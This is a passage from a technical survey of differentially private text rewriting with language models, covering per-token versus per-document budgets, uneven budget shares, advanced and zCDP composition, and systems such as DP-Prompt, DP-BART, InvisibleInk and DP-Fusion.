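In the formula, n is the number of output tokens. A 20-token summary of a long letter therefore uses as much of the privacy budget as a 20-token paraphrase of one sentence, if the temperature and clipping range are the same. Mattern and colleagues, whose earlier paraphrasing system uses the same kind of sampling, see this as an advantage over word-by-word replacement, because the output can be shorter or longer than the original.

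A language model normally ends its text by drawing a special end token. If that draw uses clipped logits like every other draw, the length is also part of the private output. A rewrite that stops after 30 tokens can change an observer's odds by a factor of at most e^(30ε), where ε is the per-token budget. But the owner has to state a budget before the run, and it must cover the longest text the system could produce. Without a cap on length, no budget can do that. DP-Prompt takes the number of tokens, n, as a setting, and Utpala and colleagues limited the open models to 150 new tokens.

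At low budgets, rewrites usually run to the length cap. With a per-token ε of 1.33 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the model draws the end token at most about once in 16,000 tokens, so almost every rewrite reaches the cap.

The owner must also choose the cap without looking at the text. If the cap were set to the length of the original, the length of the rewrite would disclose the original's length, and the guarantee would cover only originals of equal length, as it does for word-by-word replacement.

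Utpala and colleagues rewrote each document three times with every open model and temperature to see how much the results vary. An owner who released all three versions would need a privacy budget that covers 450 tokens.

### One addition of noise for the whole text

DP-BART adds its random noise before it generates any text. BART, the language model it uses, has an encoder that turns text into numbers and a decoder that turns the numbers back into text. The encoder produces 768 numbers for each input token. Igamberdiev and Habernal cut every input to 20 tokens, which gives a vector of 15,360 numbers. They clip each number to between −C and C, with C = 0.1, add random noise to each one, and pass the noisy vector to the decoder.

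Each clipped number can differ by at most 2C between two texts, so the straight-line distance between two clipped vectors of length n is at most 2C√n, here 24.8. Adding normally distributed noise scaled to that distance gives an (ε, δ) guarantee for any two documents. To reduce the noise, Igamberdiev and Habernal permanently set about three quarters of the numbers to zero, the same ones for every text, and retrained the model on public data to compensate. The remaining 3,640 numbers give a distance of 12.1. At ε = 500 and δ = 10^−5, this lowers the noise's standard deviation from 0.90 to 0.44, which is still about four times the largest value any clipped number can have. (The paper labels these figures as variances, but they fit its formula only as standard deviations.)

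Everything the decoder does is post-processing, so the rewrite uses the same privacy budget whether it has 5 tokens or 500. Input length does matter, because an input of 200 tokens instead of 20 would multiply the distance, and so the noise, by √10, or about 3.2. Cutting the input to 20 tokens avoids this but loses content. On film reviews, the F1 of a classifier trained on the texts falls from 0.86 to 0.72 before the system adds any noise, because 20 tokens hold only the opening of a review.

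### Per token or per document

Utpala and colleagues list DP-Prompt as a document-level method, while Li and colleagues class it as token-level. Both descriptions come from the same proof, which lets the two originals be any two documents, bounds what one output token can reveal about them, and multiplies that bound by n, the number of output tokens. The disagreement is over whether to report the per-token bound or the total.

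Li and colleagues give reasons for using the per-token figure, some of them from Mattern and colleagues. It takes less computation and does not depend on the dataset, so an owner can set the temperature without knowing how long the texts will be. Simply adding up the per-token budgets also gives a loose total, as the correction for large budgets above shows. When Li and colleagues converted the token-level systems' budgets to totals for flight enquiries, using the average sentence length, the ranking of the six systems in their attack did not change.

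A recipient sees the whole rewrite, and only the total budget limits how much it can shift their odds about the original text. The protection a per-token budget gives also depends on how the model splits words. If one tokeniser treats "Boilerjuice" as a single token and another as three, the same output word uses three times as much budget with the second. This is why *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* and other recent comparisons fix a total budget for each document.

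The per-token ε is also easy to misread as a token-level guarantee. DP-Prompt uses the whole original to choose each token, so the proof gives only nε for the finished text, even when two originals differ in just one word. The same holds for DP-MLM, because its model scores each replacement using the whole context.

*DP-IPI* (2026) describes a system for clinical notes that randomises only the words a detector flags as indirectly identifying and copies the rest. Its experiments use DP-MLM's method with per-token budgets of 25 to 100, the same values as for DP-MLM itself, which randomises every word. But in *DP-IPI* these per-token budgets do not give a finite total for the document, because two notes that differ in a copied word can never produce the same output. The detector's decisions also depend on the private note, and the budget does not account for them.

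*Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which introduced the system DP-ST, sets the total budget per document by multiplying a base ε by the average length of the texts in each dataset. A base of 0.1 becomes 57.5 for Reuters news articles, which average 575 words, and 3 for a set of passages averaging 30 words. Every text in a dataset gets the same total, so a short one has more budget per word than a long one. For someone deciding whether to release a rewrite, the figures that matter are the total and the length cap that produced it.

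### Spending more on some words than others

The owner can choose how to divide a fixed total budget among the tokens. An equal division gives "the" as much budget as a surname. Meisenbacher and colleagues proposed giving sensitive words a smaller share, so they get more noise, and leaving more for the other words.

They score each word in five ways and average the scores after scaling them to between 0 and 1:

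- how much information the word carries, judged by how rare it is in standard collections of text
- its part of speech, with nouns and verbs weighted most heavily
- whether it belongs to a name, such as that of a person, place or company
- how far its meaning lies from that of the rest of the text
- how much the meaning of the text changes without it

Words with higher scores get a smaller share of the budget. Suppose the four words "Boilerjuice", "bought", "previously" and "used" score 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and have a total budget of 4. Dividing the budget in inverse proportion to the scores gives them 0.36, 0.73, 1.45 and 1.45, while an even split would give them 1 each.

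Meisenbacher and colleagues tested the scheme with two systems. 1-Diffractor replaces each word with one near it in a sorted list. For DP-BART, they split each document into sentences and gave each sentence the sum of its words' shares. Their attackers tried to identify the author or the author's gender from Yelp and Trustpilot business reviews and from blog posts. The static attacker learned from original texts, and the stronger, adaptive attacker learned from rewritten ones. Weighted shares did better than equal shares in 15 of 18 comparisons using the static attacker and 13 of 18 using the adaptive one.

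The gain in privacy was clearest with DP-BART on Yelp reviews by ten authors. At a total of ε = 1,000, the adaptive attacker's F1 fell from 61.2 with equal shares to 37.3 with weighted shares. A classifier trained on the rewrites to judge whether reviews were positive scored 93.53 with weighted shares, only slightly below the 93.99 for equal shares.

The test set has 1,618 positive reviews and 112 negative ones, so a classifier that labels every review positive is 93.53% accurate. The reported score is a micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy for this task, and its spread over three training runs is 0.0. The classifier had almost certainly learned to label every review positive.

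Meisenbacher and colleagues tried to correct for the unbalanced set by subtracting a baseline of 96.65 for constant guessing. That is the F1 for the positive class alone, not the measure they report. Training on the original reviews gives 95.09, which is below this baseline. Their trade-off score, relative gain, therefore divides one negative number by another, which hides the problem. The useless classifier gets a relative gain of (93.53 − 96.65)/(95.09 − 96.65) = 2.0, twice that of the original reviews. With the right baseline, its relative gain is zero. Correcting the attacker's baseline as well changes the relative gain from the published 1.89 to −0.25 for weighted shares, and from 1.23 to −0.26 for equal shares.

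The attacker probably did worse because the rewriting destroyed the text as a whole, since nothing about sentiment survived either. A Yelp review averages 181 words. If it has ten sentences, each gets about 100 of the total budget of 1,000, and DP-BART needs far more than that to produce a usable sentence. On BBC news articles with the same total budget, weighted shares cut the F1 for recognising the topic from 90.5 to 33.9 and raised perplexity from 11 to 15,207. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that splitting documents into sentences affects quality. The effects were much smaller with 1-Diffractor, which works word by word anyway. On Yelp, the adaptive attacker's F1 fell from 92.2 to 88.4 with a total budget of 91 and did not fall with a total of 181.

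*A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, a larger experiment by members of the same group, separates the effects of these choices more clearly. It combines five ways of cutting a text into words and short phrases with six ways of dividing the budget, including equal shares. Each of the 30 combinations was tested on Trustpilot and Yelp reviews at three total budgets, for 180 set-ups. The totals were 0.1, 1 and 5 times the average review length, or 5.2 to 260 for Trustpilot and 18.7 to 935 for Yelp. The experiment again measured relative gain, this time without the faulty baseline.

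An analysis of variance then estimated how much of the difference between set-ups each choice accounts for. The last column is each row's share of the total sum of squares.

| Source of difference | F-statistic | Part of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 165.0 | 58% |
| Dataset | 38.4 | 7% |
| Way of cutting the text | 5.6 | 4% |
| Way of dividing the budget | 4.0 | 3% |
| Interaction of cutting and dividing | 0.6 | 2% |
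| Unexplained | | 26% |

The methods of cutting and of dividing the budget both have statistically significant but small effects (p < 0.001 and p = 0.002, respectively). The best and worst methods differ in average relative gain by 0.029 for cutting and 0.032 for dividing. The interaction is not significant, so an owner can choose the two separately. Of the 435 possible pairs of combinations, 25 differ significantly, and in 21 of those the worse combination used KeyBERT, a keyword finder, to divide the budget. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for avoiding KeyBERT than for preferring any particular alternative. The size of the total budget mattered about fifteen times as much as either choice.

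### Whether uneven shares keep the guarantee

Both studies report the total as if the composition theorem covered it. The theorem allows each budget to depend on earlier private outputs, but not directly on the original text. In these studies, the budget shares come from scores computed on the original text.

Suppose a program randomises a word and prints the budget it used beside the result. If the budget is fixed, printing it reveals nothing about the word, so the program stays just as private. If the owner computed the budget from the text, a printed "0.36" tells the reader that the hidden word scored high, and perhaps that it is a name. The theorem compares two texts under the same budgets, so it doesn't cover cases where the budgets differ too.

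For sampling from clipped logits, the total budget still holds when the text affects how it is divided among tokens. The bound derived for DP-Prompt puts every token's probability between e^(−R)/V and e^R/V, whatever the text. If token i has budget ε_i, then R is ε_i/2 for that token. If the budgets always sum to ε, the probability of any particular output of n tokens lies between e^(−ε/2)/V^n and e^(ε/2)/V^n. That probability can then differ between two texts by a factor of at most e^ε, even if they divide the budget differently. An owner could therefore use weighted shares with DP-MLM, provided that every text has the same total and every word goes through the sampling step.

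Neither study used such a system. DP-BART adds more noise as a sentence's share of the budget shrinks, and the vector for a 20-token sentence has 15,360 numbers, enough to estimate the variance of the noise to within about 1%. Anyone who saw the vector could therefore estimate the sentence's share and learn something about its scores. Two texts whose shares differ by a tenth would be easy to tell apart, whatever the stated ε and δ. A recipient sees only the decoded text, which may hide the noise level, but no privacy proof covers an observer who sees only that text.

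The word-by-word systems in the two studies rely on metric DP, and there the problem is more basic. Metric DP scales the permitted factor by a distance d between inputs:

$$\Pr[M(x)=z]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon\,d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')=z].$$

Only words with similar meanings must be hard to tell apart. If x and x′ are the same word, d is 0 and the factor is 1, so the two output distributions must be identical. With weighted shares, "good" might get a budget of 0.4 in one review and 1.5 in another. It would then come through unchanged more often in the second review, which breaks the definition for every value of ε. Equal shares have the same problem because both studies divide a fixed total by the number of words, so "good" gets ten times as much budget in a 20-word review as in a 200-word one.

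An owner could repair the scheme by first spending part of the budget on a private rewrite, then computing the scores from that rewrite. The theorem permits this because the shares would then depend only on an output the budget already covers. The scores would be noisier, and less budget would remain for the second pass.

Both studies also leave most stopwords, such as "the" and "of", unrandomised. In word-by-word replacement these words pass into the output unchanged, so, as with the words that DP-IPI copies, no finite total budget covers two texts that differ in one of them. Both studies used the NLTK software library, whose standard English stopword list includes "not", "he" and "she". How often a writer uses stopwords is also a well-known clue to authorship, which the attackers on Yelp were trying to determine.

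## The advanced composition theorem and when it helps with text

The basic theorem adds up the worst case of every run, but a long series of runs almost never hits the worst case every time. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this fact to prove the advanced composition theorem in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010). Their theorem gives a smaller total for many small budgets if a small δ is allowed. It doesn't lower the total for a handful of rewrites. It can lower the total a lot when the owner adds up budgets per token instead of per rewrite, provided each token's budget is small.

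### The theorem in two forms

Suppose k mechanisms read the same text, each is ε-differentially private, and later ones may depend on earlier outputs. For any δ above zero, all k outputs together satisfy (ε_total, δ)-differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The first term grows with the square root of k, and the second grows linearly with k. For small ε, the second term is close to kε², which is much less than kε. For a thousand releases at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 27.1, while the plain sum is 100.

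Kairouz and colleagues later proved a tighter second term:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=k\,\varepsilon\,\tanh(\varepsilon/2)+\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad \tanh(\varepsilon/2)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This lowers the total for the thousand releases to 21.6. This version also covers releases with different budgets. The first term becomes the sum of each ε_j·tanh(ε_j/2), and the sum of the squared budgets replaces kε² under the root. If the releases have their own δs, their sum is added to the δ in the formula.

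### Privacy loss as a random sum

The proof follows a quantity called the privacy loss. For an output z and two candidate originals x and x′, it is

$$Z=\ln\frac{\Pr[M(x)=z]}{\Pr[M(x')=z]},$$

where x is the true original. The loss is the amount by which z shifts an observer's log-odds towards the truth. It is random because z is random, and it is negative when z happens to point to the wrong text. An ε-differentially private mechanism keeps it between −ε and ε. As Steinke shows, the loss from several independent runs is the sum of their separate losses, so composition becomes a question about sums of random numbers.

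Randomised response gives the simplest such sum. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2020) describes this sum as a random walk that starts at zero. Each true answer moves the walk up by ε, with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and each false answer moves it down by ε. The average step is ε·tanh(ε/2), which is where the tanh in the formula comes from.

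The average privacy loss has to be smaller than ε for any mechanism. If the loss were always exactly ε, every output that x can produce would be e^ε times as likely under x as under x′. That is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1 under both x and x′. Dwork and colleagues' main technical step was to show that a worst-case loss of ε limits the average loss to the order of ε².

At ε = 0.1, the average step is 0.005, a twentieth of the largest possible step. After a thousand steps, the walk is on average at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 3.2. It reaches 100 only if all thousand answers are true. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random variables, the walk ends more than ε√(2k·ln(1/δ)) above its average with probability at most δ. Here that margin is 16.6, and adding it to 5.0 gives the 21.6 above. Dwork and colleagues used Azuma's inequality, which also works when each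 mechanism depends on earlier outputs.

### How many releases it takes

The margin is large when there are few releases, and then the formula gives more than the plain sum. Setting the formula below kε and solving for k gives

$$k>\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\big(1-\tanh(\varepsilon/2)\big)^{2}}.$$

At δ = 10⁻⁶ the numerator is 27.6. The denominator is always below 1, so the theorem helps only with 28 or more releases, however small the budgets are. This minimum rises quickly with ε, as the third column of the table shows.

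| ε per release | Average loss as a share of the maximum | Releases needed before the formula beats the plain sum | Releases needed before the chance that every loss is maximal falls below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 31 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 49 | 30 |
| 1 | 46% | 96 | 45 |
| 2 | 76% | 487 | 109 |
| 5 | 98.7% | about 154,000 | 2,058 |
| 10 | 99.99% | about 3.4 billion | about 304,000 |

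The original 2010 formula is even more limited. When ε is above about 0.69, e^ε − 1 exceeds 1 and the formula's second term alone is larger than the plain sum, kε, so the formula never gives a smaller total for any number of releases.

The formula is an approximation, and one might hope that a sharper theorem would help with, say, ten rewrites. For randomised response, however, all ten losses are maximal with probability

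$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}\right)^{10}\ge\frac{1}{2^{10}}=\frac{1}{1{,}024},$$

which is about a thousand times a δ of one in a million. The exact optimum that Kairouz and colleagues derived puts a number on what is left to save. To lower the total from 10ε to 10ε − s, δ must be at least the probability above times (1 − e^−s). With δ = 10⁻⁶, s is therefore at most about 0.001. For ten runs at ε = 1, where all ten answers are true 4.4% of the time, the best possible total is 9.99998.

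No theorem that uses only each run's ε can do better, because randomised response is itself a mechanism with that ε. The last column of the table shows roughly when the exact optimum begins to save a useful amount, which is sooner than with the formula but never before 20 releases. Any improvement for ten rewrites has to come from using more information about how the mechanism works.

### Counting tokens instead of rewrites

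A language model that samples from clipped scores makes one private choice per token, so ten rewrites of 30 tokens each involve 300 choices, well past the threshold of 96 for ε = 1 per choice. The plain sum gives a total ε of 300, the formula of Kairouz and colleagues gives 230, and their exact optimum is about 207. This doesn't contradict the limit on ten releases, which applies when we know only that each run is private at ε = 30.

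Token choices made with the exponential mechanism also leak less than randomised response with the same ε. Durfee and Rogers (2019) identified the reason in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, a property they called bounded range. A mechanism has ε-bounded range if, for any two neighbouring inputs, its possible privacy losses all lie in one interval of length ε. Differential privacy alone allows an interval of length 2ε, from −ε to ε, and randomised response can produce a loss at either end.

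The earlier example of choosing among a thousand words at ε = 1 shows the difference. For the two texts with different right words, the possible losses are +½, −½ and 0. For the pair that came close to the basic theorem's bound, one word gives a loss of almost 1 and the others almost 0, and the original text rarely leads to that one word. In both pairs the losses span an interval of length 1. A large loss in one direction therefore rules out a large loss in the other, and the large loss must also be rare.

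This limits both the average and the spread of the total. Durfee and Rogers used bounded range to halve the margin for the spread, which brings 300 choices at ε = 1 down to 196. Dong and colleagues then used it to reduce the average as well:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=k\Big(a-1-\ln a\Big)+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{2}\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

For the 300 choices this gives 82.5.

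Dong and colleagues also found the exact optimal bound for bounded-range mechanisms, in two versions. The first is for mechanisms fixed in advance, and a computer can evaluate it quickly. The second is for an attacker who chooses each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs. They proved that such an attacker usually learns more, though they believe the difference is small. For general ε-differentially private mechanisms, this freedom makes no difference. Generated text needs the second version because a language model's next-token scores depend on the tokens it has already written. That version is a recursive formula that takes too long to compute for more than a few releases, but the formula above also covers such an attacker and is easy to compute.

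### Keeping the account in ρ

Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, makes the bookkeeping simpler. It limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss with a single number ρ. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring inputs and all t ≥ 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\le e^{t(t+1)\rho}.$$

The right-hand side is exactly what a normally distributed loss with mean ρ and variance 2ρ would give, so ρ-zCDP says roughly that the loss is no worse than such a variable. The expectation of e^{tZ} for a sum of independent losses is the product of the separate expectations, so the values of ρ simply add up. At the end, the owner converts the total into an ordinary guarantee, for any δ:

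$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Steinke shows that any ε-differentially private mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. When the exponential mechanism chooses a token, ρ is only a quarter of that, because the mechanism has ε-bounded range. Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, observe that composing mechanisms with ε-bounded range is nearly the same as composing ε/2-differentially private mechanisms. Putting ε/2 into Steinke's rule gives ρ = ε²/8.

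The value ρ = ε²/8 follows from a bound on the variance of Z. Let K(s) be the logarithm of the average of e^{sZ} when the outputs come from the other text, x′. Then K(0) = 0, and K(1) = 0 because the average of the probability ratio under x′ is 1. The second derivative of K is the variance of Z under a reweighted distribution, which is at most ε²/4 because Z lies in an interval of length ε. The function K(s) − (ε²/8)·s(s − 1) is therefore concave and equals zero at s = 0 and s = 1, so it cannot be positive when s > 1. Setting s = t + 1 gives the definition of zCDP with ρ = ε²/8.

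The 300 choices at ε = 1 cost ρ = 300/8 = 37.5, which converts to

$$37.5+2\sqrt{37.5\times 13.8}\approx 83.$$

This total is a document-level guarantee, like the plain sum it replaces.

The owner should add up all the ρs before converting to ε. One 30-token rewrite has ρ = 3.75, which converts to an ε of about 18. For ten such rewrites, converting each ρ and then adding gives about 181, while adding the ρs first and converting once gives 83.

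Systems that add normally distributed noise, like DP-BART, benefit in the same way. For them, ρ is the squared distance between the two clipped vectors divided by twice the noise variance. A rewrite calibrated to ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ by the conversion above has a ρ of about 0.0175. Ten such rewrites have a total ρ of 0.175, which converts to ε = 3.3, compared with 10 from simply adding the budgets. Ten rewrites are enough for this saving because the privacy loss from such noise is very rarely close to its stated ε. The saving is proportionally much smaller at DP-BART's published budgets because they are so large. With the noise it uses for ε = 500, ten rewrites have a total ε of about 4,200 instead of 5,000.

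An owner may want to combine different systems, such as a DP-BART rewrite followed by a token-by-token one. Cesar and Rogers proved a bound for such mixtures by translating all the mechanisms into concentrated differential privacy. An analyst first commits to a list of privacy parameters, then uses the earlier results to choose the next parameter and mechanism at each step. Earlier bounds required the order of the parameters to be fixed in advance. With this bound, a text owner can read the first rewrite before choosing a large or small budget for the second, provided both were on the list.

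### Where the gain runs out

The ε²/8 rule needs fewer tokens than the general theorem to give a smaller total than the plain sum. It needs 10 at ε = 1 and 28 at ε = 4. But ε²/8 grows faster than ε and equals it at ε = 8. From there on, the ρ of a series of tokens is at least as large as their plain sum, even before the margin is added. The table gives the total for 300 tokens at δ = 10⁻⁶. Where a formula gives more than the plain sum, the table shows the plain sum, which still holds.

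| ε per token | Plain sum | General advanced theorem | ε²/8 rule | Formula of Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 300 | 230 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 782 | 683 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,841 |
| 137 | 41,100 | 41,100 | 41,100 | 41,100 |

The sharper formula of Dong and colleagues still saves some budget when ε is above 8, but only roughly 1 + ln ε per token, which is 3.3 at ε = 10 and 5.9 at ε = 137. At ε = 137 this is about 4% of the plain sum, and the saving outweighs the margin only after about 3,700 tokens. The saving is small because the worst-case loss is no longer rare at large budgets. Randomised response at ε = 10 returns the true answer 99.995% of the time, which leaves hardly any randomness to average out.

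Many published rewriting settings lie in this range, including those of *Just Rewrite It Again* and *DP-IPI*. *DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) tested DP-Prompt as a baseline with clipping ranges of 5 and 50 and five temperatures from 0.75 to 1.75. The per-token formula gives these ten settings budgets between 5.7 and 133. Only two are below 8, and both use the narrow range, which consistently produced garbled output. For the smaller of these two budgets, the plain sum over 900 tokens is 5,143. The ε²/8 rule lowers it to about 4,120 and the sharper formula to about 3,140, but neither is a meaningful guarantee.

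*With Privacy, Size Matters* uses a budget of about 1.33 per token, which is low enough for the rule to work well. For 150 tokens, the rule lowers the total from 200 to 76. But DP-Prompt still produces gibberish at 10 per token, so better accounting helps it mostly at budgets where its text is already useless. Producing readable text at a moderate total requires a smaller budget per token without making the model's token choices nearly random.

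### Clipping only what the private text adds

A language model's scores mostly reflect grammar, style and general knowledge, which the model has without reading the private text. DP-Prompt clips the whole scores, so its clipping range has to be wide. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) runs the model both with and without the private text and clips only the difference between the two sets of scores to between −C and C. It then adds the clipped difference back to the scores from the run without the text, which it calls the public scores. On medical notes, the differences were spread about a tenth as widely as the scores. Clipping at C = 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged, while clipping the whole scores required a C of about 8 to do the same.

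InvisibleInk does not rewrite a single text. It generates a new text that resembles a batch of B private reference texts, and it averages the clipped differences over the batch. Two inputs are neighbours if one of the B references in the first is an empty string in the second. One reference can therefore move any averaged score by at most C/B. For T tokens at temperature τ, the cost is

$$\rho=\frac{T\,C^{2}}{2B^{2}\tau^{2}}.$$

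This is the ε²/8 rule with a per-token ε of 2C/(Bτ). A total of ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to ρ = 1.35, which allows a per-token ε of 0.147 over 500 tokens. Simply adding the 500 per-token values would give a total ε of about 74.

The system also allows a form of top-k sampling. Ordinary top-k sampling removes the privacy guarantee because its list of the k best tokens depends on the private text. Vinod and colleagues instead build the list from the public scores alone, including every token whose public score is at most 2C/B below the k-th highest. One reference can shift a score by no more than C/B, so this list always contains the k best tokens that any single reference could produce. It was only about ten tokens longer than the public top-k list.

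In the main experiment, TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, generated 1,000 imitations of hospital discharge summaries. The quality measure, MAUVE, scores how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of real ones. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, InvisibleInk scored about 71% to 74% with 8 to 16 model runs per token. An earlier method by Amin and colleagues, which clips the model's whole token scores, needed 64 to 128 runs to reach 70% to 72%. Each reference appears in only one batch, so by parallel composition the guarantee for all 1,000 texts is the same as for one.

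Text generated without private references scored 68.6% on the same measure, so the private notes added only a few points. With seven references per batch and ε = 1, the score was 66.9%, slightly below the score without references. A classifier trained on imitations of Yelp reviews gives clearer evidence that private content carries over into the generated text. It sorted real reviews into 50 combinations of business type and star rating with 33% accuracy using seven references per batch, compared with 29% for the earlier method using 127. The researchers warn that poor texts can do well on such tests if they contain the right keywords.

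With one confidential letter, B = 1 and there are no other references to hide it. The neighbouring relation must also change, because a recipient would try to tell the letter from other letters, not only from an empty page. Two letters can each move a score by C in opposite directions, which doubles the per-token ε and quadruples ρ. With C = 1 and τ = 1, the per-token ε is then 4, and the total for a 150-token rewrite is about 430. This is far below DP-Prompt's 20,600 at 137 per token, but it still gives no real protection. A total ε of 10 would require a C of about 0.07. The letter could then change the relative odds of any two tokens by a factor of at most 1.14, so the rewrite would be close to what the model would write without the letter.

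### Protecting only the marked words

DP-Fusion, a system by Thareja and colleagues, protects only part of the text. A tagger marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and case numbers. For each new token, the model runs once on the document with all marked words replaced by placeholders, and once per group with only that group's words restored. The system mixes each group's token probabilities with those of the fully masked run, giving the group's run the largest weight that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the masked run's probabilities. It then averages the mixtures over the groups and draws the token from the result.

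Two documents are neighbours here if removing all the words of one group from one of them gives the other. In the Boilerjuice review, the company name is the only word in its group, so the guarantee compares the review with and without that name. It doesn't cover the complaint itself or the customer's writing style, which the definition treats as public. Replacing the name with a competitor's takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the stated ε doesn't directly limit how well an observer can tell the two companies apart. Words that the tagger misses are also unprotected, and an off-the-shelf tagger missed 3.9% of the sensitive words in the test documents.

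The distance that DP-Fusion limits is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a relative of the quantity in the definition of zCDP. It adds up over tokens in the same way. The final conversion, for m groups, T tokens and a limit of 2β_i on the divergence for group i, is

$$\varepsilon_i=T\,\ln\!\left(\frac{m-1}{m}+\frac{e^{4\beta_i}}{m}\right)+\ln(1/\delta).$$

The second term applies even to a single token. The experiments use δ = 0.001, which makes the term 6.9. Steinke recommends a δ of at most 10⁻⁶, a thousand times smaller, and using 10⁻⁶ would add another 6.9 to every ε.

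On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with outputs of up to 900 tokens, DP-Fusion's reported ε ranged from 16 to 66. The researchers measured perplexity on the original document, so a low value means that the original remains easy to predict, not just that the rewrite is fluent. DP-Fusion scored between 1.42 and 1.46, compared with 1.03 for paraphrasing the full document without protection and 4.26 at best for DP-Prompt.

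Deleting the marked words and paraphrasing the rest also scored 1.46, which makes it the more demanding comparison. A language model judged which of the two paraphrases kept more information, and it preferred DP-Fusion's 45% of the time at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. An attacker picking the true words from five candidates, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time, succeeded 27.7% of the time after deletion and between 26.0% and 29.3% with DP-Fusion. DP-Fusion therefore performs much like deletion on these documents, which contain few sensitive words. The researchers report a wider gap on medical texts that contain more of them.

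Rewriting the same document a second time doubles the first term of DP-Fusion's formula but not the second, so an ε of 16 becomes about 25 and an ε of 66 becomes about 125.

### Longer outputs under a fixed total

Both systems become less useful as the output gets longer. InvisibleInk has to lower C in proportion to 1/√T to keep the same total, so the private texts have less influence on each token. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) measured the same effect in PMixED, on which DP-Fusion's mixing is based. PMixED protects individual records in the data used to fine-tune a set of models, and answering queries uses up its budget. For outputs between a hundred and a million tokens, it kept at most 56% of the improvement from the private data. At a million tokens it kept between 1% and 3%.

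Their own method kept 98% throughout, but under a guarantee other than differential privacy. It trains 128 versions of a model on overlapping halves of the private data and adds noise to a token choice only where the versions disagree. It bounds how much all the tokens together reveal, on average, about which half is the real one. This bound also grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the allowance per token can be tiny because most tokens need no noise. An average bound does not protect every text in the worst case. But when the researchers made some of the models memorise a planted string, the system produced it at nearly the same rate whether or not the real model had memorised it.

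## Splitting a fixed budget over several rewrites

An owner with a fixed total budget must choose how many rewrites to make. One rewrite that uses the whole budget can carry the same formal guarantee as ten that share it. Each of the ten would be less accurate, but their errors differ, so a reader could compare them and keep what they have in common. For a yes/no fact or a number, one can calculate whether the ten releases together are as good as the single one. This is harder for texts, because a reader has no obvious way to combine them.

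### Yes/no answers and numbers

Suppose the reviewer answers the Boilerjuice question by randomised response with a total of ε = 3. A single answer is true with probability e³/(1 + e³), or 95.3%. If the reviewer gives three answers at ε = 1 instead, each is true 73.1% of the time, and the majority is right with probability

$$0.731^3+3\times 0.731^2\times 0.269\approx 0.822.$$

All three answers agree 41% of the time, and the observer is then exactly as sure as after the one strong answer. Otherwise, a true answer and a false one cancel, leaving only the evidence of a single answer at ε = 1, although the reviewer has used a budget of 3. Matching the strong answer takes eleven answers at ε = 1, for a total of 11. *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited* (2020), which deals with surveys of many people, estimates that replacing one report at ε = 4 takes roughly seven reports at ε = 2, for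 a total of 14.

Laplace noise has the same problem. Its variance is 2Δ²/ε² for a budget of ε and a sensitivity of Δ. Dividing the budget by k multiplies the variance by k², and averaging k independent answers divides it by k, so the average has k times the variance of one answer at the full budget. For example, a star rating from 1 to 5 has a sensitivity of 4. One answer at ε = 3 has a standard deviation of 1.9 stars, while the average of three answers at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 3.3 stars. The median of the three has slightly less variance than the average, at 2.9 times that of the single answer instead of 3 times.

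With normally distributed noise, splitting a zCDP budget over several answers loses no accuracy. An answer with noise variance σ² uses a budget of ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). If the budget is split evenly over k answers, each has a variance of kσ², and averaging them brings it back to σ². The shares need not be equal. Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues (2025) prove in *Private Lossless Multiple Release* that answers with budgets ρ and ρ′, averaged with weights proportional to those budgets, are exactly as accurate as a single answer with budget ρ + ρ′.

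Splitting ρ over several noisy answers loses no information, because both ρ and the information in an answer are proportional to 1/σ². When someone combines independent answers, the values of 1/σ² add up, just as the ρs do. An ordinary ε is proportional to 1/σ, so halving it cuts the information to a quarter, and two such answers together give only half the original information.

*Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the effect of splitting a fixed budget depends on the accounting rule. The paper's attacker tries to work out one person's value from repeated noisy averages of a group with and without that person. With normally distributed noise and basic composition, the attacker's error grows in proportion to L log L, where L is the number of copies, so the attacker does better with a single release. With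 zCDP, the error does not change with L. By the paper's noise formula, under basic composition with a total δ of 10⁻⁶, the average of three copies of one number has 3.2 times the variance of a single release. The smallest error still comes from releasing each average once, even when the two kinds of average can have different shares of the budget.

### Why texts cannot simply be averaged

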